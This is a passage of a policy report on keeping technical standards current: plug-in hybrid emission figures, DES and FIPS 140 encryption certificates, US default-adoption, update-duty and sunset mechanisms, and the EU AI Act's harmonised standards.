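Regular checks may also discourage tuning. In *ICCT*, a 2017 statement reprinted by Brave New Europe, Tietge argues that the gap grew much less in the United States because independent testing of cars in use had long been standard there. American and European cars and rules differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

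### Cost, comparability and lead time

Laboratory tests put every car through the same conditions, whereas road data come from varying ones. When the Spanish magazine km77 lowered the top speed in its road tests and started them later in the day, in heavier traffic, the average gap fell by 18 percentage points for the 20 cars it tested both ways. Differences between two models in drivers' records might likewise reflect how their owners drive. This is a good reason to keep a laboratory test for ranking individual models, but the average of millions of cars on the road can still show whether the test is too optimistic.

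Road data also arrive late and incomplete. Díaz and colleagues had readings for about 42% of the conventional and hybrid cars registered in 2021, but only 13% of those registered in 2023. For 2023, the gap for conventional cars and ordinary hybrids is 19% if the researchers weight the sample to match all registrations and about 23% if they do not. According to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, the European car makers' association, ACEA, objected to an earlier ICCT study, arguing that drivers' records were not fully representative and that the meters were too new to show a trend. The point about the meters was fair at the time, but the plug-in gap has since widened in every year of data.

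Carmakers stress the cost of losing credit for their cars, not the cost of collecting the data. A maker that misses its CO2 target pays €95 per excess g/km for every new car it registers, so one that registers a million cars and misses by 5 g/km owes €475 million. Writing to the Commission's president for ACEA and the parts suppliers' association, Källenius and Zink (2026) argued in *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* that a stricter utility factor would devalue investments worth billions and threaten jobs. Most plug-in hybrids would also exceed 50 g/km, the limit for various incentives.

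Källenius and Zink also point out that the electric share ranges from around 15% in Romania to almost 50% in Scandinavia, and argue that governments should improve charging instead of penalising the technology. Carmakers cannot make owners plug in their cars. But the official figure is supposed to predict emissions, so low charging rates are a reason to raise it, whoever is responsible for them.

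Carmakers plan models years ahead, so lead time is a stronger objection when a correction comes without warning. In this case they had known about the second step since 2023. The Commission now promises regular updates based on real driving from 2030. According to the European Environment Agency, it must also publish a method by 31 December 2026 for using fuel-meter data to adjust each maker's average emissions from 2030, and assess whether this is feasible. Díaz and colleagues think such a mechanism could start in 2027.

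## Government approval of encryption products, with expiry dates

One day before its correction for plug-in hybrids was due, the European Commission proposed postponing it. The United States and Canada kept to a comparable deadline for older encryption products. On September 21, 2026, certificates issued under an outdated standard stopped qualifying products for use in new government systems.

Encryption turns data into a form that only someone with the right key can read. The US government approves encryption methods and, separately, the products that use them. Product certificates expire on a set date. For its best-known method, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government relied instead on a review every five years, and DES remained approved for 28 years.

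### Five reviews of the Data Encryption Standard

DES protected federal data that was sensitive but not classified. The method was public, so its strength depended on a secret key of 56 binary digits. An attacker without the key could try every possible key, but there were 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion. In 1977 the government judged that this would defeat any practical attack for an expected life of 15 years, according to *Announcing Proposed Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS)* (2004), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that maintains such standards.

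| Review completed | Decision | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Reaffirmed | DES had become an American National Standard in 1981, and the financial industry used it widely |
| 1987 | Reaffirmed with minor editorial changes | The financial industry depended on it |
| 1993 | Reaffirmed, and extended to software | NIST thought the key long enough for the standard's expected life |
| 1999 | Kept for old systems only | A machine had found a key by trying one after another |
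| 2005 | Withdrawn | DES no longer gave federal data the security it needed |

The 1998 machine cost $250,000 and took 56 hours to break one message, according to NIST's *Enhancements To Data Encryption And Digital Signature Federal Standards* (1999). It had tried only a quarter of the keys, which works out to about 90 billion a second. At that rate, an average message would have taken 112 hours.

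After somebody first found a DES key by exhaustive search, NIST advised agencies that DES was still adequate for many uses. After the 1998 attack, it said it could no longer support DES for many applications. NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) made Triple DES, which applies DES three times with different keys, the preferred method. Agencies could keep ordinary DES in existing systems, so some could comply with the standard while using encryption that a well-funded attacker could break in days. NIST's *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46–3* (2005) ended this on May 19.

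### Why the reviews did not bring an earlier replacement

NIST opened the third review of DES with *Proposed Reaffirmation of FIPS 46-1, Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1992), asking the public whether to reaffirm, withdraw or revise the standard. The 15 years that the government had expected DES to last were already over, but NIST had no replacement ready. DES was then the only approved method for protecting unclassified computer data, so withdrawing it would have left agencies without one until NIST issued another.

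Work on a successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), began only in January 1997. NIST explained that confidence in a new method takes a long time to build, because other cryptographers must try to break it. NIST withdrew DES a little over eight years after work on AES began. To complete the same process by 1998, it would have had to start around 1990, three years before it reaffirmed DES for the third time. Even that would have been too late for data that had to stay secret for years afterwards, since an attacker can store an encrypted message and break it once machines improve. The reviews covered whether DES was still adequate, but it would have been more useful to consider how soon work on its successor had to begin.

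Established users also favoured keeping DES. Educative's *Exploring the History of DES*, part of an online course, reports that the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, withdrew its endorsement in 1988, but that NIST's predecessor kept the standard mainly to satisfy the financial industry. Triple DES made delaying a replacement seem less risky, because NIST could recommend it whenever ordinary DES became too weak. The government's interests may also have contributed. It restricted exports of strong encryption for years, and many cryptographers were suspicious when NIST announced the competition for a stronger standard.

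The reviews helped prompt NIST to plan for a replacement. In 1993 it promised to consider stronger alternatives at the next review. GCN's *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (2001) reports that Edward Roback, head of NIST's computer security division, said a check-up in 1996 made it clear DES would not last forever. NIST therefore started work on AES more than a year before the 1998 attack. The schedule led officials to review the standard regularly but did not require them to have a replacement ready.

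### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

A strong encryption method gives little protection if a product uses it badly, for instance by generating keys that an attacker can guess. The United States and Canada therefore require their agencies to use products tested against FIPS 140, which belongs to the series of Federal Information Processing Standards that also included DES. It applies to cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting inside a larger product.

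An independent, accredited laboratory tests each module. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, then reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. More than 1,000 modules had active certificates in spring 2026, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*.

808bits' unsigned blog post *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) outlines this conformity assessment. The module must implement approved methods correctly, be able to erase its keys, and test itself when it starts. Above the lowest of four security levels, hardware must also resist or respond to tampering. The assessment does not cover the application that calls the module, the people with access to it, or how they manage the keys.

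Even within the module, the assurance has limits. NIST certified the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, at Level 1, the lowest level. The certificate applies only when the module runs in its approved mode, and it does not cover the strength of keys that users load from outside. Validation also cannot catch a flaw in an approved method. Some certified products once used Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST had approved and that many cryptographers suspect has a back door.

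Some buyers don't use the certified configuration. A sales engineer told 808bits that over 90% of customers who buy one company's certified key-storage devices switch off FIPS mode. The figure is second-hand and its source is anonymous, but if it is roughly right, many organisations run certified devices in a mode the certificate doesn't cover.

### When a security patch voids the certificate

A certificate covers one exact version of a module. If a researcher finds a flaw in a certified module and its maker fixes it within a week, the certificate does not cover the fixed version. NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as plain text, so an agency that installs the fix officially goes from protected to unprotected, while an agency that keeps the flawed version still complies. The rule therefore gives false assurance and discourages people who know about the flaw from fixing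 it.

The YubiKey is a small device that people use to prove their identity to a computer. 808bits describes a certified model that was weaker than the ordinary consumer model because of the self-tests that FIPS 140 requires at start-up. A private buyer who knew this could choose the consumer model and do without the certificate, but a federal agency that needed validated encryption could not.

The government has since relaxed the rule for cloud services. FedRAMP (2025), the federal programme that reviews the security of these services, noted that agencies must both use validated modules and patch their software, which is sometimes impossible. It now generally prefers a patched module without validation to a validated one with known flaws. A provider may still keep the flawed version if it has addressed the danger another way.

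Providers that use patched modules must disclose them and show that major new versions are submitted for validation within six months of release. FedRAMP reasons that many updates leave the tested encryption functions unchanged, so a patched version keeps most of the assurance gained from testing the previous one. The risk is that a patch introduces a new fault and providers use it before any laboratory has tested it.

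FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) goes further by requiring only cloud services in Class D, which has the strictest rule, to use validated modules or updated versions of them. Class C services should do so, and Class A and B services may choose whether to. Suppliers have adapted as well. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, offers both certified modules and patched updates of them, according to its *The role of FIPS 140-3 in the latest FedRAMP guidance*.

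### The expiry of FIPS 140-2 certificates

A FIPS 140 certificate for an encryption module normally lasts five years. During that time the module is on NIST's Active list, and agencies may use it in new and existing systems. Afterwards it moves to the Historical list, and agencies may keep it only in systems that already have it. If NIST and its Canadian partner revoke a certificate, agencies must stop using the module.

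These limits let the two governments phase out a whole edition of the standard. They began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3 in September 2020, and a year later stopped accepting most new ones under FIPS 140-2. NIST considered requests for extensions, and the last of the late FIPS 140-2 modules arrived by the end of March 2022. Every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate was due to become Historical after September 21, 2026.

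The transfer apparently went ahead as planned. Ivezic (2026) reported it that day in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, and there is no sign of a general extension. The change affected purchases more than existing systems, so nobody had to switch anything off. In a notice titled *FIPS Evolution*, the security equipment maker Advantor Systems told customers that from September 22 it would sell its FIPS 140-2 products only for existing installations, unless a government contracting officer made an exception.

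The clearest exception concerns voting machines. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission, which certifies them, normally requires an Active module, but a manufacturer may have designed a machine around a module that expired during testing. FIPS 140-2 modules on the Historical list cannot go back for re-evaluation, so the manufacturer would have to fit a different module, at considerable cost. The commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) allows a machine submitted before January 1, 2027 to keep a Historical module if the commission agrees. The manufacturer must justify the choice and show that the module's methods still meet current NIST standards. The exception is sensibly designed because it has its own end date and requires someone to check whether the old module is still sound.

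### How long validation takes

NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) showed 181 modules going through validation on November 30, 2026. Many were waiting for the laboratory or the maker to answer questions, rather than for NIST.

*FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from the certification-tracking project sec-certs, shows that an Intel module spent at least 341 days on the list between June 2025 and May 2026, including 250 days awaiting review. For a set of Fortinet wireless access points, sec-certs recorded at least 348 days, including 183 awaiting review. Two cases are too few to establish an average delay, and neither total includes the laboratory's work before submission.

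The wait for a review may have become shorter since then. NIST's November list showed 13 modules awaiting review. Nine had been waiting for about a month or less, while the other four, all from the memory-chip maker SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. A laboratory must pay a fee before review can begin, so NIST may not have caused those delays.

NIST has also tried to shorten the queue by offering interim certificates, which last two years instead of five. It introduced them in June 2024 for modules submitted before that year, and says they have greatly sped up its work.

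### The benefits and costs of expiry

A FIPS 140 certificate expires without anyone acting, whereas OSHA's exposure limits and Britain's Class 0 rating stayed in force because removing them required a regulator to act. A maker that wants to keep selling to the government must have its product validated again under the current edition, and it has the motive and technical knowledge to do this. Unlike a sunset clause for a whole regulation, an expiring certificate leaves the requirement in place. Because of the Historical list, agencies also don't have to replace every working system at once.

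But the expiry date has little to do with the condition of any particular product. A well-made FIPS 140-2 module lost its status on the same day as a poor one. Unless somebody revokes it, the Go module's certificate will remain valid until November 12, 2031, even if researchers find a serious flaw next month. Five years is a very long time in software, so expiry does little to resolve the conflict over patches.

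A new certificate can also be based on old requirements. FedRAMP notes that FIPS 140 takes its definition of a module's boundary from a 2012 international standard.

When a certificate lapses suddenly, customers can fall out of compliance through no fault of their own. The security assessor Coalfire reported that many certificates lapsed on June 30, 2022, after NIST changed its requirements for methods of agreeing on keys. Cloud services that relied on those modules no longer met the FedRAMP rules in force at the time.

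Slow validation can also leave too few products to buy. Large quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, so NIST has approved replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, included both in April 2025, but its certificate did not come until November 2026. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either method by December 2026. Browsers already offer post-quantum key agreement, so an organisation that must use validated encryption may be less well prepared than an ordinary web user.

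If a maker released a new version every year and each took 19 months to get a certificate, the newest certified version would always be between 19 and 31 months old. FedRAMP's tolerance for patched modules does not solve this, because FedRAMP clarified in October 2026 that a new method added in an update does not count as validated. Even after certification, customers may have to wait for their suppliers, since many products contain a copy of the encryption library that only the supplier can replace.

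NIST has at least set a date for this transition well in advance. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) identifies the vulnerable standards and their replacements. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, the main vulnerable methods, after 2030. With DES, NIST gave no end date until the standard was already failing. This time the replacements exist and agencies have about four years' notice, but a supplier that has not yet begun validation could wait nearly half that time for its certificate.

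## US laws that force regulators to review old standards

When a FIPS 140 certificate expires, the manufacturer has to act, but the government does not have to update the requirements behind the certificate. The United States has tried three ways of keeping such requirements up to date. Under default adoption, a revised standard becomes binding after a set time unless the regulator objects. Under a recurring duty, companies must move to the latest approved edition on a fixed schedule. Under a sunset clause, a rule ends on a set date unless the regulator renews it.

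| Mechanism | What starts the clock | Time allowed | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default adoption (toys and infant products) | The standards organisation notifies the regulator of a revision | 90 days to reject it; otherwise it binds after 180 days | The new edition becomes law |
| Recurring duty (nuclear plants) | A plant adopts an edition of the engineering code | 10 years, now up to 25 for plants on recent editions | The plant moves to the last edition the regulator approved |
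| Expiry (the SUNSET rule) | The regulator issues or reviews a rule | 10 years, or at least 5 more for older rules | The rule ends |

### Default adoption for toys and infant products

ASTM International, a private standards organisation, publishes voluntary standards for toys, bassinets and toddler beds. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 made its toy standard, ASTM F963, mandatory from February 2009. The Act also required the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to issue mandatory standards for durable infant products that were substantially the same as the voluntary ones, or stricter.

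When ASTM revises one of these standards, it must notify the CPSC. The revision becomes law 180 days after the notification unless the CPSC tells ASTM within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety and that the existing standard will stay. For infant products, the CPSC may set a later effective date.

CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) describes how the 2023 toy standard went through this process. ASTM notified the agency of the revision on October 23, 2023, and the agency had until January 21, 2024 to object. The CPSC asked for comments, received two, and voted 4–0 to publish a notice accepting the revision. The new edition became binding on April 20, 2024.

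One change extended the standard to newer products that the old text didn't cover. Since 2016 the standard had restricted water beads and other materials that swell, because a child who swallows them can die of a blocked intestine. But it covered only items that were small when the buyer received them, and products later appeared that were larger at first and posed the same danger. The 2023 edition covers beads inside a shell that a child could break or dissolve, and toys sold already swollen that can shrink and swell again. The CPSC thought this was an improvement but not enough, and told its staff to draft a stricter rule of its own.

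On September 23, 2022, the CPSC's commissioners voted unanimously to reject a 2022 revision of the bassinet standard and keep the mandatory rule from 2013, which used that year's ASTM edition with some stricter requirements. *Joint Statement of Chair Hoehn-Saric and Commissioners Trumka and Boyle* (2022) explained that the revision was weaker and would have allowed compact bassinets, which have no legs. Parents can put these on beds or countertops, where babies have died in falls, and on soft surfaces, where a bassinet that tips over can suffocate a baby. Consumer Reports' *CR comments to the CPSC on the revision to the voluntary standard* had also urged the agency to keep the existing rule.

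CPSC staff then worked with ASTM's committee on a better version. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bassinets and Cradles* (2025) reports that ASTM submitted it on August 25, 2025, and it became binding on February 21, 2026. A bassinet must now have either a top rail at least 16 inches above the floor, or sides that stay at least 7.5 inches high under load and a sleep surface that barely bends. The new edition also limits the slope of the sleep surface. The veto seems to have led to a safer standard, although the 2013 requirements stayed in force for more than three years after the vote.

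### Why default adoption is lawful

US agencies may not use dynamic references, but the CPSC's standards change whenever ASTM revises them and the agency does not object. This is allowed because the ban limits only what agencies do in their own regulations, and Congress decided that these revisions would take effect. The CPSC's regulations still cite one dated edition at a time. After each accepted revision, the agency issues a direct final rule that replaces the old edition with the new one, and the Director of the Federal Register approves the reference.

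The law lets an agency change a rule without public comment where comment is unnecessary. The CPSC argues that this exception applies because the statute would make the new bassinet standard binding even if the agency did nothing, so comments on the direct final rule could not change the result. The agency had already asked for comments on the revision while it could still reject the revision. On this reasoning, a serious objection to the direct final rule would delay only the update of the printed regulations.

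The CPSC's veto also helps to answer the constitutional concern about handing lawmaking to a private committee, because ASTM is easier to describe as subordinate when a federal agency can reject the text it proposes. A court challenge to one of the infant-product standards did not settle the question because, according to Public Citizen, a federal appeals court dismissed it in July 2021 for being filed too late.

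### How default adoption can fail

Default adoption depends on the standards organisation notifying the regulator. ASTM published five revisions of its bassinet standard after the CPSC issued its 2013 rule, but told the agency only about the fifth, in 2022, so the adoption process never began for the other four. The omission may have done little harm, since one of the 2016 editions was substantially the same as the mandatory rule, but it shows that a private body can delay the process by not sending a notice.

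A weaker standard can also become law if the CPSC misses the 90-day deadline or overlooks a change. In 2017 ASTM added a clause to its toy standard without a ballot. The clause in effect exempted push and pull toys from an 85-decibel noise limit. The CPSC noticed and excluded the clause but let the rest of the revision take effect.

The 2023 edition set a new limit of 94 decibels for these toys when a child moves them. The CPSC concluded that this was as safe as the old limit, which assumed the toy was 25 cm from the child's ear. A standing toddler's ear is about 63.5 cm from a push toy, and laboratories measure the sound at 50 cm. Sound gets weaker with distance, so 92.3 decibels at the ear corresponds to 92.3 + 20 log₁₀(63.5/50), or about 94.4 decibels, at the microphone.

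The correction for distance is reasonable, but it explains only part of the increase. The old limit was based on allowing 90 decibels at the ear, while the new one is based on 92.3. With the old allowance, the new limit would have been about 92. The CPSC disclosed the change in a footnote and pointed out that the standard recommends both values. The difference is small, but a regulator with 90 days to review a long document could easily miss something more serious.

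States have limited power to make up for such a mistake, because once a federal standard is in force, a state cannot keep a different requirement for the same risk unless the CPSC grants an exemption. A revision that is too weak puts children at risk. Manufacturers may prefer the old edition if a stricter one would make them pay to redesign products, but they gain nothing when the regulator is slow, because the new edition takes effect anyway. The CPSC still uses this process regularly. In May 2026 the CPSC (2026) announced that a new toddler bed standard would replace the 2019 edition on August 29.

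### The ten-year update at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, makes plant operators responsible for updating their inspection and testing programmes. Its rules incorporate codes written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for inspecting and testing components such as pressure vessels. Until 2024, every operator had to bring its programmes into line with the latest approved edition of these codes every ten years.

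ASME publishes a new edition, normally every two years. The NRC then reviews it and incorporates it by reference, often with conditions. Each plant adopts the latest approved edition when its own ten-year period ends. The reference is still static, so it avoids the legal problem with dynamic references, but no plant can keep its old edition forever.

The NRC's conditions protect against a weak revision. The NRC's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026) explains that some conditions add to the safety a code provides, while others excuse plants from provisions that research or experience has shown to be stricter than necessary. Since 1999 the agency has had to identify and justify every part of a code it does not adopt.

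If the NRC stops approving editions, however, the duty achieves little, because plants would reach their deadlines with nothing new to adopt. Approval lags even in normal times. The NRC approved ASME's 2021 code in August 2024 and proposed adopting the 2023 edition only in February 2026.

The NRC relaxed the duty in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers Code Cases and Update Frequency* (2024), which lets a plant keep the same edition for two consecutive inspection periods, but only if it already uses the 2017 edition or a later one. Each period lasts 10 or 12 years, so with a one-year extension a plant can keep the same edition for up to 25 years.

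The agency's case rested mainly on cost and flexibility. It estimated net savings of $45.6 million to $56.2 million, mostly for industry, and said operators would face less uncertainty when planning inspections. The NRC has also said that new editions do not significantly change the code's approach, which makes it less important to adopt each one quickly. The condition about the 2017 edition may reflect improvements in testing. According to slides by GSE Solutions (2025), an industry firm, tests under the code since that edition have checked whether components can still do what their design requires.

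The change could greatly increase the age of the code in use. If a plant adopts an edition that is already three years old, that edition could be 28 years old by the time the plant has to replace it, compared with 13 under the old rule. Operators save money by updating less often, while workers and people living nearby bear the risk that a defect will go undetected longer than it would have under a newer edition. That risk is hypothetical so far, because the rule took effect only in August 2024 and plants may still update earlier.

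The NRC has made or proposed three further changes since then:

- In September 2025 it introduced a faster way to approve ASME's "code cases", which are voluntary alternatives to parts of the codes. NRC's *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Unconditioned Code Cases* (2025) uses a direct final rule for uncontroversial cases that need no conditions.
- In February 2026 it proposed to adopt the 2023 edition, which it described as a deregulatory step that would save between $9.5 million and $11.7 million.
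- It has also proposed, as part of a broad overhaul of plant licensing, to let operators request alternatives to more of its requirements on codes and standards, according to American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*.

Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), argued in an agency press release that its regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies". Alternatives to the code's requirements can help, since they let a plant use a better method without waiting for a whole new edition. But they also let operators choose which parts of the code to modernise, and operators have little reason to volunteer for a stricter inspection.

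### The SUNSET rule of 2021

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tried a much harsher approach in the last days of the first Trump administration. Its rule, *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (SUNSET), would have made most of the department's regulations expire unless officials reviewed them in time. These regulations have about 18,000 sections and cover subjects including food, medicines and hospitals.

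Each regulation would have expired at the end of the fifth calendar year after the SUNSET rule took effect, the tenth after the department issued the regulation, or the tenth after its last review, whichever was latest. If the rule had taken effect in 2021 as planned, a regulation from 1995 would have lasted until the end of 2026. A review in 2025 would have extended it to the end of 2035. The head of the department could also have extended a regulation once, by up to one year, in the public interest.

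The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had some good evidence that merely requiring reviews was not working. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses. HHS's *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* cites a 2019 internal study that found officials treated reviewing existing rules as a "rainy day" activity. After a 2011 presidential order to review existing rules, the department planned 83 reviews and had completed 33 by the end of August 2013, while issuing 247 rules. By April 2017 it had completed 19 of another 40 reviews.

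Broughel (2021) adds in *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas* that the department could identify only three regulations in a decade that resulted from the reviews required by the 1980 Act. The department also estimated that it had never edited 85% of its regulations from before 1990, though this is weaker evidence of neglect because an old regulation may still be sound. Broughel attributes the neglect to the lack of a penalty for skipping a review. Small businesses can sue an agency over a missed review, but this does not seem to have made reviews routine. Other laws also rely on scheduled reviews. California's AI law, for example, requires one every year.

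The proposed remedy was a poor fit for outdated safety rules because a safety test that missed a new hazard could have passed either stage of the process. Officials would first have assessed whether a regulation significantly affected many small businesses. If it did not, its expiry date would have been postponed by ten years without anyone examining whether it still worked. If it did, a full review would have considered changes in technology, among other factors, but the review's main purpose was to reduce the burden on small businesses.

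### Objections and withdrawal

The department finished the SUNSET rule in less than three months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 4, 2020 | HHS proposes the rule |
| December 18, 2020 | The White House receives the final version for review, before comments on the Medicare part have closed |
| January 19, 2021 | HHS issues the final rule |
| March 9, 2021 | Santa Clara County, California, and others sue |
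| March 2021 | HHS delays the rule by a year, and later by another six months |
| October 29, 2021 | HHS, under the Biden administration, proposes to withdraw it |
| May 27, 2022 | HHS announces the withdrawal, which takes effect on July 26 |

The proposal drew more than 500 written comments, almost all of them opposed, according to HHS's *Withdrawing Rule on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2022). Opponents included state governments, tribes, medical organisations and large industry associations. Companies also rely on regulations, and they would have had to track thousands of expiry dates.

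HHS gave two main practical reasons for withdrawing the rule. Reviews on this scale would have taken staff away from other public health work, and the department had misjudged how likely useful regulations were to expire. It estimated that dropping the rule would save between $69.9 million and $75.5 million a year in staff time and public comments. The original estimate of the rule's annual cost was only $8 million to $25 million.

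Broughel thought regulations were unlikely to expire by accident, since this seems to be very rare in states with similar rules, such as Idaho and New Jersey. He estimated the SUNSET rule's benefits at $5.1 billion to $27.5 billion. The lower figure comes from the three regulations that had followed earlier reviews. One was expected to save about $6 billion and the other two to cost about $4.7 billion, so the result depends heavily on a single regulation. The estimates include savings but not the value of any protection the two costly regulations provided.

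The department also concluded that the expiry provision was unlawful, because it set end dates for thousands of regulations without considering what each did for public health or who relied on it. A court had applied a similar principle when it rejected OSHA's attempt to tighten hundreds of exposure limits at once and required separate evidence for each. The need to justify each change separately therefore makes it hard to update or abolish many standards at once. However, no court ruled on the SUNSET rule, and HHS acknowledged that its new leaders had different priorities.

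### The 2025 order on energy rules

In April 2025, President Trump returned to the idea with Executive Order 14270, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, which told ten agencies and parts of agencies to add expiry dates to their energy regulations by September 30, 2025. Existing regulations would end a year later unless the agency asked for public comment and found an extension justified. New regulations would last no more than five years at a time.

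The order's exemption, like its default, favours deregulation. The White House budget director can exempt a new rule from expiry if it reduces regulation overall, but not if it adds protection. A rule that loosens a safety requirement could therefore become permanent, while one that tightens it would need regular renewal.

The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America’s Energy Regulations* (2025) that regulations without an extension would be gone by September 30, 2026. At two of the agencies, the results have come later and been much more modest than announced. The order applied only as far as existing law allowed and exempted permitting systems authorised by statute. The NRC concluded in *The Sunset Rule* (2025) that these and other limits excluded the "vast majority" of its regulations.

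The NRC nevertheless set several rules to expire, mostly ones that nobody used. They included a fast-track hearing procedure that had never been used, another procedure last used in the 1970s, and record-keeping rules that duplicated others. These will lapse on January 8, 2027 unless the agency extends them, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026).

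A more important item on the list was the NRC's requirement that designers of new reactors assess what would happen if a large aircraft hit the plant. The NRC gave this requirement an expiry date, arguing that newer rules covered such hazards and that the extra safety no longer justified the cost. Congress.wiki's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) records that the NRC withdrew the date in January 2026 after adverse comments, then restored it in April after responding to them.

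The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission and gas pipelines, selected 53 regulations to expire unless it extended them. Camacho (2025), in *FERC to sunset 53 regulations under Trump executive order*, reports that the list contained no significant orders from the previous 25 years, unlike drafts circulated inside the agency. FERC received a serious objection to one item, on standards for smart electricity grids, so its procedure required it to reconsider that item separately. FERC's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting* (2025) took effect on December 5, 2025, and the others were due to expire a year later.

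The two agencies chose mostly unused regulations, so they avoided much of the danger of expiry but also lost most of the benefit. Removing a hearing procedure that nobody uses shortens the rulebook without showing whether the important safety requirements still work.

### The same outdated limit under each mechanism

OSHA's limit for trichloroethylene is 100 ppm. Under a default-adoption procedure like the CPSC's, ACGIH's lower value would have become law unless OSHA found that it did not improve safety. Workers would probably have been better protected decades ago, but employers could have faced a limit that nobody had checked for feasibility, since the CPSC's procedure doesn't require that check.

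A recurring duty by itself would have changed nothing, because employers would have had to adopt the latest limit OSHA had approved, which is still 100 ppm.

Expiry would have put the most pressure on OSHA but also exposed workers to the most risk. If the agency had missed its deadline, the federal limit would have disappeared, leaving inspectors to rely on the general duty clause. Employers who wanted no limit would have had a reason to delay the review. Under default adoption, the same delay would have brought in the stricter limit.

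## The EU AI Act and its harmonised standards

Default adoption, recurring duties and expiry dates can keep a standard current only once it exists, and the European Union's standards for AI have been late. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than two years before the first harmonised standard under it gained legal effect. The duties that most of the standards are meant to explain do not begin until December 2027. Outdated standards therefore cannot yet have caused harm under these rules, though they could later.

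The Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides whether someone gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Among other things, makers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow people to oversee the system and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate or how to measure it, and leaves those details to standards.

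### How a citation gives legal protection

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, as EU product law has since 1985. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them. For AI, it asked CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. The Commission assesses each finished standard and, if it approves, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the Act, any maker that follows a cited standard is then presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers.

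In February 2026, the European Commission described its role in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work but cannot vote. Before citing a standard, Commission staff will use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. The Commission maintains that it may not interfere in the technical content as long as the standard fits the law. The procedure includes no scheduled reassessment after citation.

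A published standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. But on July 23, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described the first standard as providing a presumption of conformity, nearly 12 weeks before the Commission cited it.

Certificates under international standards do not give a presumption of conformity either. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system, and decided that the standard rested on a different idea of risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act deals with risks to people outside it. A buyer is therefore mistaken to treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with the Act.

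### Systems that makers may assess themselves

The EU AI Act lets makers assess many of their own high-risk systems without an outside check. For others, it may require assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AI for recruitment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or justice | The maker |
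| AI for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices or toys | Whoever the law on that product requires |

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The 2026 amendment to the Act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) clarifies that if the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also applies standards, or Commission specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems.

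For biometric systems and some products, following a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity and also lets the maker do without an outside assessor. If the standard missed a new hazard, the maker could lawfully skip the assessment most likely to find it. Recruitment software requires no outside assessor in any case, so finding its hazards depends heavily on how well the standard specifies what to test.

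### From the request to the first duties

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed this deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
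| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems |
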